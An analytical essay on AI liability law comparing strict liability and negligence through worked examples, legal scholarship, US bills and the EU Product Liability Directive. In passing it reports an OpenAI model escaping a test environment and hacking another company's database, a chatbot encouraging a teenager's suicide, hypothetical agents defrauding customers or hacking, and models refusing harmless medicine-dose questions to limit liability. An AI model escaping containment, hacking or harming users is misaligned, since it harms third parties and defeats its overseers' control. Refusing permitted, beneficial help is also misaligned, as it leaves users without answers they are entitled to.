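In *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989), the legal scholar Marcel Kahan disputed the idea that an injurer's expected liability drops suddenly once it takes due care. He argued that a negligent injurer should owe only for harm that its negligence caused. In the example, the chance of an accident is 10% without the programme and 6% with it, so six of every ten accidents would have happened anyway. If a careless developer pays only for the other four, its expected charge falls from 10*r* to 4*r*. Even if victims can always prove fault, *r* must then exceed 0.5 for the programme to save the developer money, as under strict liability. If victims can't always prove fault, *rf* must exceed 0.5, so negligence gives developers a reason to run the programme in fewer cases than strict liability does.

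Suppose that the chance of an accident falls steadily from 10% to 6% over the first $2m of spending, so a developer that spends $1.9m has a 6.2% chance. If a developer that falls short of proper care must pay for every accident, spending another $0.1m saves it $6.2m in expected damages. If it must pay only for the accidents that proper care would have prevented, spending another $0.1m saves it $0.2m, so the step disappears.

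Kahan's version requires knowing which accidents taking care would have prevented. That is easy when a warehouse leaves its door unlocked and a thief walks in. It is much harder when a developer skips a month of adversarial testing and a criminal later finds a weakness in the model, because nobody knows whether the testers would have found it.

A court that knew only the averages would estimate a 40% chance that the programme would have prevented a given accident. If the court required proof that prevention was more likely than not, the careless developer would pay nothing for any of its accidents. If the programme prevented six accidents in ten instead of four, the same court would make the developer pay for all ten. Damages proportional to the probability would avoid both extremes and give Kahan's result on average. For AI, then, negligence can be much weaker than the simple model suggests,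 or about as strong, depending on a rule of proof that courts wrote for other kinds of accident.

### Why Weil prefers strict liability

Weil's case for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* starts with the argument that it spares courts from deciding what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. In the example's terms, a legislature should choose strict liability if it expects *f* to be low, or *e* to be close to *f*.

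Weil's other argument for strict liability concerns precautions that don't exist yet. A court can blame a developer for ignoring an established practice, but hardly for failing to invent a new one. Suppose a developer already spends the $2m on precautions that negligence law requires, and another $1m of research would cut its chance of an accident from 6% to 4%. The research would reduce its expected damages by $2m under strict liability with full damages, but would save it nothing under negligence, because it already owes nothing. This is a strong argument for applying strict liability to a technology that nobody knows how to make reliably safe.

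A defender of negligence can answer that the required level of care rises over time. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, so once several developers adopt a technique, the others have to follow. But this gives the inventor of the technique little incentive to develop it, and doing so may even raise the standard the inventor must meet.

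American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier development could qualify, since only a few firms do it and the harm could be very large. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add activities to this category and typically don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession.

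The rule about common activities may become a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the latest Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, doesn't count any activity in common use as abnormally dangerous. As more companies learn to build dangerous models, building them becomes more common and so harder to classify as abnormally dangerous, even if the total danger is growing. A legislature could remove the obstacle by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous.

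### What strict liability might suppress

Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard, with qualifications. His main argument is the familiar one that strict liability makes developers pay for all of the harm even though they receive only part of the benefit. He thinks this argument is especially strong for general-purpose models.

One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose each answer is worth $50 to users beyond what they pay, earns the developer $1 and does $5 of expected harm to users who misuse it (the figures are invented). Society gains a net $46 from each answer. Under strict liability, the developer loses $4 on each, so it has reason to make the model refuse. Under negligence, a court that weighs benefits against risks would find the answers reasonable, so the developer would keep providing them.

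Weil replies that the state should subsidise the benefits and still charge developers for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change what the model does, because a developer with a large government grant still loses $4 on each answer. Only a subsidy tied to particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and no agency could run one for the enormous range of things people do with these models. This is a good answer, and it makes the subsidy a weaker remedy than it looks in theory.

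Still, the argument is much stronger for some harms than for others. If cautious models refuse to discuss doses, users may pay more for a model that will, which would let its developer collect more of the benefit. When a model refuses to help design a new pathogen, the public loses very little. A defender of strict liability could therefore limit it to the most dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan cites Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson, for this narrower rule.

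Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. One model may be able to attack a power grid on its own, a second to find flaws in sophisticated code and a third to find flaws in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, so a court sorting them would have to do the same weighing that courts do openly in negligence cases. He adds that when many models can carry out cyberattacks, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. The statutes can avoid part of this difficulty by defining the harm instead of the capability, but they then need a threshold of harm.

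He also argues, as Shavell did, that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when the harm would bankrupt the developer. But this holds only if a jury that has just seen a catastrophe is willing to clear the company that caused it.

### Evidence of fault, and reasons not to create it

Ramakrishnan concedes that existing negligence law has gaps. Outside narrow circumstances, a company has no duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. In the example, *r* would be zero, however easily the customer could prove fault. He suggests that courts recognise a duty to avoid releasing agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

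He proposes making fault easier to prove when a system clearly malfunctions. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, a jury could infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was not careless. Suppose victims recover 60% of the harm and this change raises their chance of proving fault from 30% to 70%. Even if courts also blamed 30% of careful developers, a careless one would have enough reason to spend the $2m.

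When conduct is obviously wrong, this brings negligence close to strict liability, but it still allows for reasonable mistakes, such as a plausible medical diagnosis that turns out to be false. It would help less when a model does what a criminal asks, since the model may not have malfunctioned.

A dispute about fault can also inform the public, because victims have to find out what the company did. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that damage to reputation can deter companies more than the money they lose in court, but he doesn't think this justifies making an injured person's case harder to prove. The size of an award also often depends on how badly the company behaved, so victims would look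 for evidence of its conduct even if they didn't have to prove fault.

The search for evidence also discourages companies from studying dangers, because a study can be used to prove fault. Suppose victims recover 60% of their losses when they prove fault, and can prove it in 30% of cases if the company has never studied the danger but in 90% if its own files describe it. A careless company expects to pay $1.8m without a study and $5.4m with one. After a study, it would therefore spend $2m on precautions instead. Since the study raises its costs by at least $0.2m, a company that cares only about its own costs won't commission one, even though the precautions would prevent $4m of harm.

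Van der Merwe and colleagues warned of this in 2024. They suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, treat such records as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some dangers. Strict liability would help in the example, because the study wouldn't affect whether the company owed anything and might show it how to have fewer accidents. But strict liability still gives companies a reason to stay ignorant about causes, because keeping detailed logs makes it easier for victims to show that a company's model harmed them, which raises *r*.

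Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors in 2024, has since become more pessimistic. He now thinks that no change to the liability rules could deal adequately with the problem, and calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks. He defends negligence as the best rule for courts to apply, but doesn't expect courts to govern frontier AI by themselves.

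### Courts and regulators

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a subsidiary role for similar reasons. If they could have only one, they would choose regulation, but they see advantages in keeping liability as well. Courts can judge precautions that no rule foresaw, and a company may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. The prospect of damages also gives companies more reason to obey safety rules when regulators can't easily check compliance. But lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent.

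Weil thinks this ranking should be reversed. Regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. If a rule is clearly worth its cost, a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will probably follow the same practices without being told.

That last claim holds only if damages are close to the full harm. In the three-level example, the $2m programme clearly passes a cost-benefit test, but a developer under strict liability skips it when victims recover only 40% of the harm. Weil's punitive damages would raise the charge, but if they failed for the legal and practical reasons already described, a rule requiring the programme would still work. Weil answers the objection that courts move slowly by saying that legislatures can settle the rule in advance, because companies respond to the liability they expect.

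Weil also accepts several limits on what liability can do. Companies may move to countries with weaker laws, or a government may take over the most advanced projects. Developers also can't be sued for some of the harm they help cause. In his example, Meta releases a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which makes OpenAI hurry and release something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm. Strict liability and negligence therefore largely fail to address the pressure that one developer's speed puts on its rivals, which is central to the race models.

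### Bills and directives

Five recent proposals and laws divide these cases differently. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a template for state legislatures. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal product liability claim. The AI Agent Accountability Act comes from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive updates the law for software.

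| Proposal or law | When the developer is liable | Harm covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Whenever its model causes the harm, whatever care it took | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1bn of property damage | Model bill, published July 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | For defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Harm from AI systems | In the Senate since 2025 |
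| AI Agent Accountability Act | If it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack | Hacking | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Draft would make it easier for third parties to sue | Harm by AI agents | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | If the product is defective, whatever care it took | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Adopted 2024; covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

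The ARCH Act adopts Weil's position. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so victims of a catastrophe wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove what happens inside a few companies' laboratories. Under the Act, a developer also couldn't defend itself by saying its model had acted on its own.

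Illinois's SB 3444 frees developers from liability for some catastrophes, using nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act. The ARCH Act instead keeps ordinary negligence law below its thresholds and adds strict liability above them. A careful developer therefore has a strong reason to keep an accident from growing past a threshold, and to dispute the total if it does.

The thresholds can cover more than disasters, because the Act adds up the harm from all of a developer's models over any twelve months. Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice to 200m people, and its mistakes cause one death a year for every 2m users. Those 100 deaths are enough for strict liability, even if the same advice saves thousands of lives. A developer with 20m users and the same error rate would stay under ordinary law. Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits therefore applies to the Act, though the Act's title doesn't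 suggest it. Limiting the thresholds to single events would remove most of the problem.

The Act is also weak for the very largest harms because it doesn't require insurance, so bankruptcy still limits what a developer pays. If a developer with $500bn causes $5tn of harm, *r* is 0.1, so strict liability gives a weaker incentive than a well-functioning negligence rule. The Act works best for accidents that cause between $1bn and a few hundred billion dollars of harm, which are large enough to trigger it but small enough for the richest developers to pay for.

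The AI LEAD Act mixes strict liability and negligence. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a guide by the law firm Leake & Andersson, one kind of design claim depends on whether a reasonable alternative design was available. That test is close to negligence, because the $2m programme in the example could count as part of the alternative design. In January 2026, McCarty's *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* reported that the bill still needed support.

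Product liability generally covers products that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan notes that it may not cover models that a company uses internally, fails to protect from theft or gives away. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. The database's owner would have had trouble suing over a defective product, since OpenAI hadn't sold the model to anyone, but it could still have alleged negligence.

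The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover such an attack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend federal computer crime law to the operators and developers of AI agents. Developers would be liable if they omitted reasonable safeguards, which is a form of negligence. The phrase "had reason to know" in the bill matters because a law that required actual knowledge would reward developers for never testing whether their agents could hack. Developers would still have some reason to avoid testing, since a test result is the easiest way to prove what they knew.

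The bill adds criminal liability, and Murphy said the heads of large AI companies could go to prison. The threat of prison could deter executives even when their company can't pay for the harm. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill. The bill faces a president who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

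Six days later, Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The draft could therefore strengthen incentives to invest in safety even without strict liability, by raising victims' chance of winning or the share of harm they recover. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

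Two broader Senate drafts could affect all of these. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. The draft would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as injuries, closing the gap Ramakrishnan found in the duty of care. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a later draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The later draft would also override state AI laws, so it might displace the ARCH Act in any state that passed it.

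The EU has strict liability for defective products but no common rule on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which left claims based on fault to national law.

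The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume either one, provided that it is at least likely. These presumptions raise the chance that victims recover at all. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a company that loses $1bn in a cyberattack can't use it. Neither can a person who loses money without injury or damage to property.

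### Does liability slow innovation?

Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the benefits. Studies of other industries have found that liability can encourage or discourage innovation.

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers with different product liability costs. Higher costs went with more spending on research and development when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was clearer for research on products than for research on production methods, which suggests that firms were redesigning products to avoid claims. But industries with dangerous products may need more research for other reasons, so this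 comparison can't fully isolate the effect of liability.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, has better evidence of cause and effect. Many American states have, at different times, limited the damages patients can win from doctors and hospitals. The paper compares medical device patents in states that adopted such limits with those elsewhere. Caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced patenting by about 14%, mostly in the fields where doctors faced the most claims. The likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits have less use for devices that prevent mistakes. The limits didn't seem to affect the most valuable patents.

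Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect in another part of the same industry. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants began to sue DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. Large chemical companies then stopped selling materials for permanent implants because the sales were tiny compared with the legal risk. Patents for implants fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. The lawsuits therefore reduced innovation by the suppliers' customers, while the suppliers' own patenting of such materials didn't change significantly.

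Ramakrishnan points to vaccines as a similar case. Liability probably drove some manufacturers out of the market. After Congress shielded manufacturers from much of it, research recovered and several new vaccines reached the public.

Together, these results suggest that liability encourages innovation when a company can respond by making a safer product, and discourages it when leaving the market costs less than making the product safe. A frontier developer could be in either position. It can hardly abandon its main business, so a charge for the harm its chatbot does should lead it to invest in safety. But it might earn only $1m a year from a company that builds medical software on its model, and strict liability for $3m of expected harm could lead it to refuse such customers, as DuPont did. None of these studies covers a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and patents and research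 budgets are poor measures of whether the new products were safe.

The size of the charge matters too. The $5tn catastrophe in the earlier example has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, so its expected cost is $500m a year. Frontier AI companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a charge of that size would barely slow a large developer, even if it could somehow pay the full $5tn in damages. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost would be $50bn a year, and a charge that reflected it might well stop some projects, which could be the right result at that level of risk.

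## Developers, deployers and misusers: who should bear the charge

A developer facing $3m of expected damages on a customer that pays it $1m can raise its price instead of refusing the customer. The customer may therefore end up paying a charge that the law places on the developer.

In the three-level example, a $2m safety programme cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 10% to 6%. Suppose the developer sells its model to one deployer, and the law makes the deployer pay for accidents. The programme cuts the deployer's expected damages by $4m, so the deployer will pay up to $4m more for the safer model. The developer gains from the programme if it can raise its fee by more than $2m. If the law charges the developer instead, the programme saves the developer $4m directly. The developer also raises its fee by about $6m to cover the remaining expected damages, which the deployer no longer pays.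 Both firms take the same precautions and end up roughly as well off as when the deployer was liable.

Firms can also shift the cost openly, by contract. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that software makers usually disclaim all liability in the terms their users accept. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. Neither kind of contract binds bystanders, who can still sue whichever firm the law makes liable. A legislature can forbid firms to shift liability by contract, but it can hardly stop them from shifting the cost through their prices.

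### One developer and several deployers

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a developer that sells one model to several competing deployers. In the paper's example, the deployers are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents.

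The developer may spend too little on safety because it bargains over fees after it has paid for the work, and each agency gives up only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer can fix a flaw for $6m, or each of ten agencies can fix it separately for $1m (invented figures). If the developer could collect only half of the agencies' $10m saving through higher fees, it would get back $5m of the $6m it spent, so it leaves the flaw alone. The agencies then spend $10m on a problem the developer could have fixed for $6m. They would all gain if each paid the developer $0.7m in advance, but they bargain separately, and each would prefer the others to pay.

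Underinvestment by the developer wastes money without making the chatbots less safe, because in the model every agency tops up the developer's work to the same target. It lowers safety only when the developer already does so much that the agencies add nothing.

Competition gives the agencies another reason to invest. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less. By Tsoy's formulas, each of five agencies with moderately similar services values a cut in accident costs 2.3 times as highly as the industry does. But competition also reduces each agency's sales and profits. If doubling the safety data halves the accidents, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's safety target by about 17%.

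Competition made developers less careful in the race models, but the agencies lose money from accidents and aren't delayed by safety work. Making deployers pay for harm to outsiders would bring them closer to the agencies' position, but the developer would still be under pressure to release its next model early.

Tsoy also considers developer liability. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, investment and profits stay the same and only the access fee rises. In this version of the model, the developer can bargain over each agency's safety work as well as the fee. If a contract can't specify that work, an agency that no longer pays for accidents has less reason to do it, and moving the liability may make the chatbot less safe.

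New liability encourages safety work by making preventable accidents more expensive, but it also makes unavoidable accidents more expensive, which shrinks the business and so the return on safety work. If the charge raises the cost of preventable accidents by 20% but cuts the product's margin by 10%, the incentive to invest in safety rises by 8%, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If it cuts the margin by 20%, the incentive falls by 4%. This economic model leaves out catastrophes, so its results apply best to everyday errors.

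### When a weak requirement reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum safety standard for deployers can make the final product less safe than it would be without one. In the paper's model, a developer first improves a general-purpose model, then a deployer adapts it and sells the product. Both can improve safety and performance, and they share the revenue in fixed proportions.

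A simplified example with invented figures shows how this happens. Each point of safety adds $2m to revenue, which the firms split equally, and adding *x* points costs a firm *x*²/8 million dollars. The standard applies only to the deployer's finished product.

| Minimum safety of the finished product | Points the developer adds | Points the deployer adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 |
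| 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | about 0.5 | about 8.5 | 9 |

Without a standard, each firm adds points until the next one would cost more than the $1m it brings in. Each spends $2m to add 4 points, receives $8m and keeps $6m.

If the law requires 7 points, the developer can do nothing and rely on the deployer to meet the requirement. The deployer spends $6.1m to do so and still makes a small profit on its $7m share. The developer also receives $7m but spends nothing, so it earns more than before, and the product is less safe. If the law requires only 5 points, doing nothing would earn the developer only $5m, so it keeps adding its 4 points.

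In this example, a standard set between 6 and 8 points backfires. Above 8, the product must be safer than it would be without the law, although the developer still leaves most of the work to the deployer. Laufer and colleagues likewise find that a standard backfires only if it is no higher than the level the firms would reach without regulation.

A standard for the developer alone never backfires in their economic model, and suitable standards for both firms can make both richer. In the example, if the developer's AI model must reach 5 points and the finished product 10, each firm adds 5 points and keeps about $6.9m instead of $6m. Without the standards, each firm adds too little because half the revenue from its work goes to the other.

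The model covers minimum standards, not liability, but a negligence rule for deployers could work similarly. If due care is 7 points and damages are high enough to make the deployer comply, the developer again has a reason to add nothing. Strict liability need not have this effect. If each point of safety lowers the deployer's expected damages by $1m, the deployer adds 8 points and the developer still adds 4, for a total of 12. But a charge that falls steeply as safety rises to 7 points and hardly at all after that would resemble the minimum standard.

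Minimum standards can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of bargaining and competition between deployers. Bargaining seems especially important, because the price can usually fall when a developer leaves more work to its customers. Standards are probably most likely to backfire when the developer's share of the revenue is fixed in advance.

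### Professionals who can't see how accurate a tool is

In the opening example, the deployer paid more for the safer model because it could tell which model was safer. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a buyer who can't tell how safe a model is. A doctor, lawyer or engineer asks an AI system whether to take a risky step, such as surgery. Sometimes the system hallucinates, giving a confident answer that is right only by chance. Checking the answer takes the professional effort and catches some hallucinations. The developer can make the system more accurate, but only the developer knows how much it has invested.

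If the professional is liable for mistakes, she checks the system's advice whenever checking is worthwhile for society. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because the professional can't see the improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than would be best for society. The professional then has less to lose from a mistake, so she may follow bad advice without checking it. A professional who cares a lot about her reputation may instead use the system too little, because she knows she won't check its advice.

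De Chiara and colleagues find that making the professional liable can be better only if it leads her to check. Once the system is accurate enough, checking is no longer worth the effort, and making the developer liable is always better. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves.

Putting the figures from the paper's numerical example into its formulas shows that a liable professional ignores the system if it is reliable less than about 14% of the time. She checks favourable answers between 14% and 89%, and trusts them without checking above that. Making the professional liable is better until the technology's starting reliability reaches about 65%, above which it is better to make the developer liable. These percentages depend on the example. A real model may also be reliable for common diseases and poor for rare ones, so one switching point for the whole technology would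 be too crude.

Another rule makes the developer liable only if the professional checked the system's output. This encourages too much checking, because checking also frees the professional from liability. If the system is so accurate that the professional doesn't check, the developer owes nothing and stops investing in accuracy. Splitting the damages between them gives each only part of the incentive they need. Better checking can also lower the system's accuracy, because a liable developer can rely on users to catch more of its mistakes.

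If everyone can see how accurate the system is, making the professional liable gives both her and the developer the right incentives, because she checks when she should and pays more for a more accurate system. This is a strong argument for independent accuracy tests, which could encourage investment without weakening the professional's reason to be careful. A developer can also accept liability voluntarily to assure customers that it will invest. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's copyright promise may work this way.

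### Physicians who know how accurate a tool is

In Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, physicians know how accurate their AI tools are, so a charge on the physician affects what the developer builds. The paper studies a 2024 federal rule that bars health care providers receiving federal funds from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the model, improving accuracy costs more for a disadvantaged group of patients, often because there is less data about them. A physician may owe damages if she follows a tool's wrong advice about one of these patients and the tool is less accurate for their group. The developer earns a fee each time she uses the tool, so it loses money when liability makes her reluctant to use the tool.

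The table puts invented inputs into Luan and colleagues' formulas, with two groups of equal size.

| Physician's liability | Accuracy for the advantaged group | Accuracy for the disadvantaged group | Advantaged patients for whom she uses the tool | Disadvantaged patients for whom she uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 65% | 56% | 26% |
| Just below the cutoff | 80% | 66% | 56% | 23% |
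| Above the cutoff | 70% | 70% | 36% | 36% |

As liability rises from zero, the developer gradually improves the tool for the disadvantaged group. At the cutoff, it switches to a tool that is equally accurate for both groups, because in the model this frees the physician from liability. The switch lowers accuracy for the advantaged group.

Below the cutoff, the tool becomes slightly better for disadvantaged patients, but the physician uses it for fewer of them. With other inputs, her use starts to recover before the developer changes the design. A small charge on the user can therefore reduce the use of a tool without improving it much. This may describe current American policy, because an executive order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes.

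A stronger charge may not help every patient. Luan and colleagues find that requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups of patients worse off, partly because the developer achieves equality mainly by making the tool less accurate for the advantaged group. They also assume that equal accuracy removes the physician's liability, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. If a court still held the physician liable, the developer would have less reason to switch.

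### Partial liability for misuse

If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a bank's computers, he should pay for the damage. But the police may never find him, and he probably can't pay. The law can instead place the charge on the developer, which can restrict access to the model and watch for misuse, or on the bank, which can repair its software.

American law may already excuse some developers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) says that a company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes. But if a company followed best practice and users got around its safeguards, the users' actions may break the legal link between the company and the harm. The company can also argue that the industry has no settled way of resisting such attacks, which makes carelessness harder to prove.

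*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a liability shield for developers that join a system of private oversight. The shield would cover only tort claims over misuse by users. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model, and they would still be liable under statutes such as consumer protection law. A weaker version would presume that the developer isn't liable but let victims prove otherwise.

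If both the developer and the bank can prevent the harm, splitting the damages may leave both with too little incentive to prevent it. Suppose break-ins cause $10m of expected harm to the bank's customers. The developer can watch for misuse, which reduces the harm by $4m, and the bank can repair its software, which reduces it by another $4m. Each precaution costs $3m. If the firms split the damages equally, each precaution saves the firm that pays for it only $2m, so neither acts. A firm will act only if it bears more than 75% of the damages, and two firms splitting the damages can't both bear that much.

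A negligence rule can solve this. Suppose the developer pays for all the harm if it didn't watch for misuse, and the bank pays if the developer did. If the bank repairs its software, the developer can either spend $3m on watching or expect to pay $6m in damages, so it watches. The bank then bears the remaining harm, so it has reason to spend $3m on repairs that reduce that harm by $4m. Shielding developers from misuse claims would remove their incentive to watch, unless they had to watch to qualify for the shield.

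*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives another reason for charging less than the full harm. In Gans's model, a bank and an attacker both use AI to search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one. The developer may give the bank access to the AI first, for a period Gans calls a defensive window. Liability in this model affects how hard the bank works on its defences, so the results don't directly show how much to charge the developer.

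Holding a bank liable for only part of the harm from an attack can be best because an attacker reacts to what the bank does. Higher liability leads the bank to repair more, but an attacker who expects this tries to strike before the repairs are done. Suppose raising the bank's liability from half of the harm to all of it makes the bank spend another $5m on defence. If expected harm falls by only $3m because the attacker rushes, half liability is better. If the bank can do the same work before the attacker gets access, expected harm might fall by $8m, which would justify full liability.

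Gans finds that when the bank starts with few flaws, the best level of liability does not fall as the defensive window gets longer, and full liability is best if the window is long enough. But delaying wider access delays the model's benefits to everyone else. If those benefits are large, a shorter window with partial liability may be better. The best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everyone at once, depending on the costs and benefits. If AI improves both sides' searches, staged release becomes the best choice in more cases, though the window need not be longer.

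A developer decides when to release its model, so charging it for some of the misuse gives it a reason to offer the bank early access. Charging the bank too gives it a reason to use that access well. If the law charged only the bank, the bank could be liable for flaws it had no chance to find.

### Choosing whom to charge

Deciding who should bear the charge should start with who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, that could be the doctor, who alone can compare the diagnosis with the patient in front of her, or the developer, the only one able to retrain the model. A fix that helps every deployer usually costs less if the developer makes it once.

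Charging the deployer can still lead the developer to make that fix if the deployer can see how safe the model is and can pay for the harm. The table uses the earlier example of the $2m programme and the $100m accident.

| Deployer | Most it will pay for the safer model | Will the developer run the programme if only the deployer is liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Can see the risk and pay in full | $4m | Yes, if it collects more than $2m of this |
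| Can't see the risk | $0 | No |
| Can see the risk but owns only $20m | $0.8m | No |

In the second case, the law can either charge the developer or require tests that let buyers compare models. Tests are better if the deployer also needs to be careful, because they leave the deployer liable.

For the third case, De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that making a manufacturer pay whatever its customers can't may help. In the example, the developer would then owe $80m after an accident, and the $2m programme would cut its expected damages by $3.2m. The developer would also have a reason to refuse customers that are both careless and poor, or to make them buy insurance.
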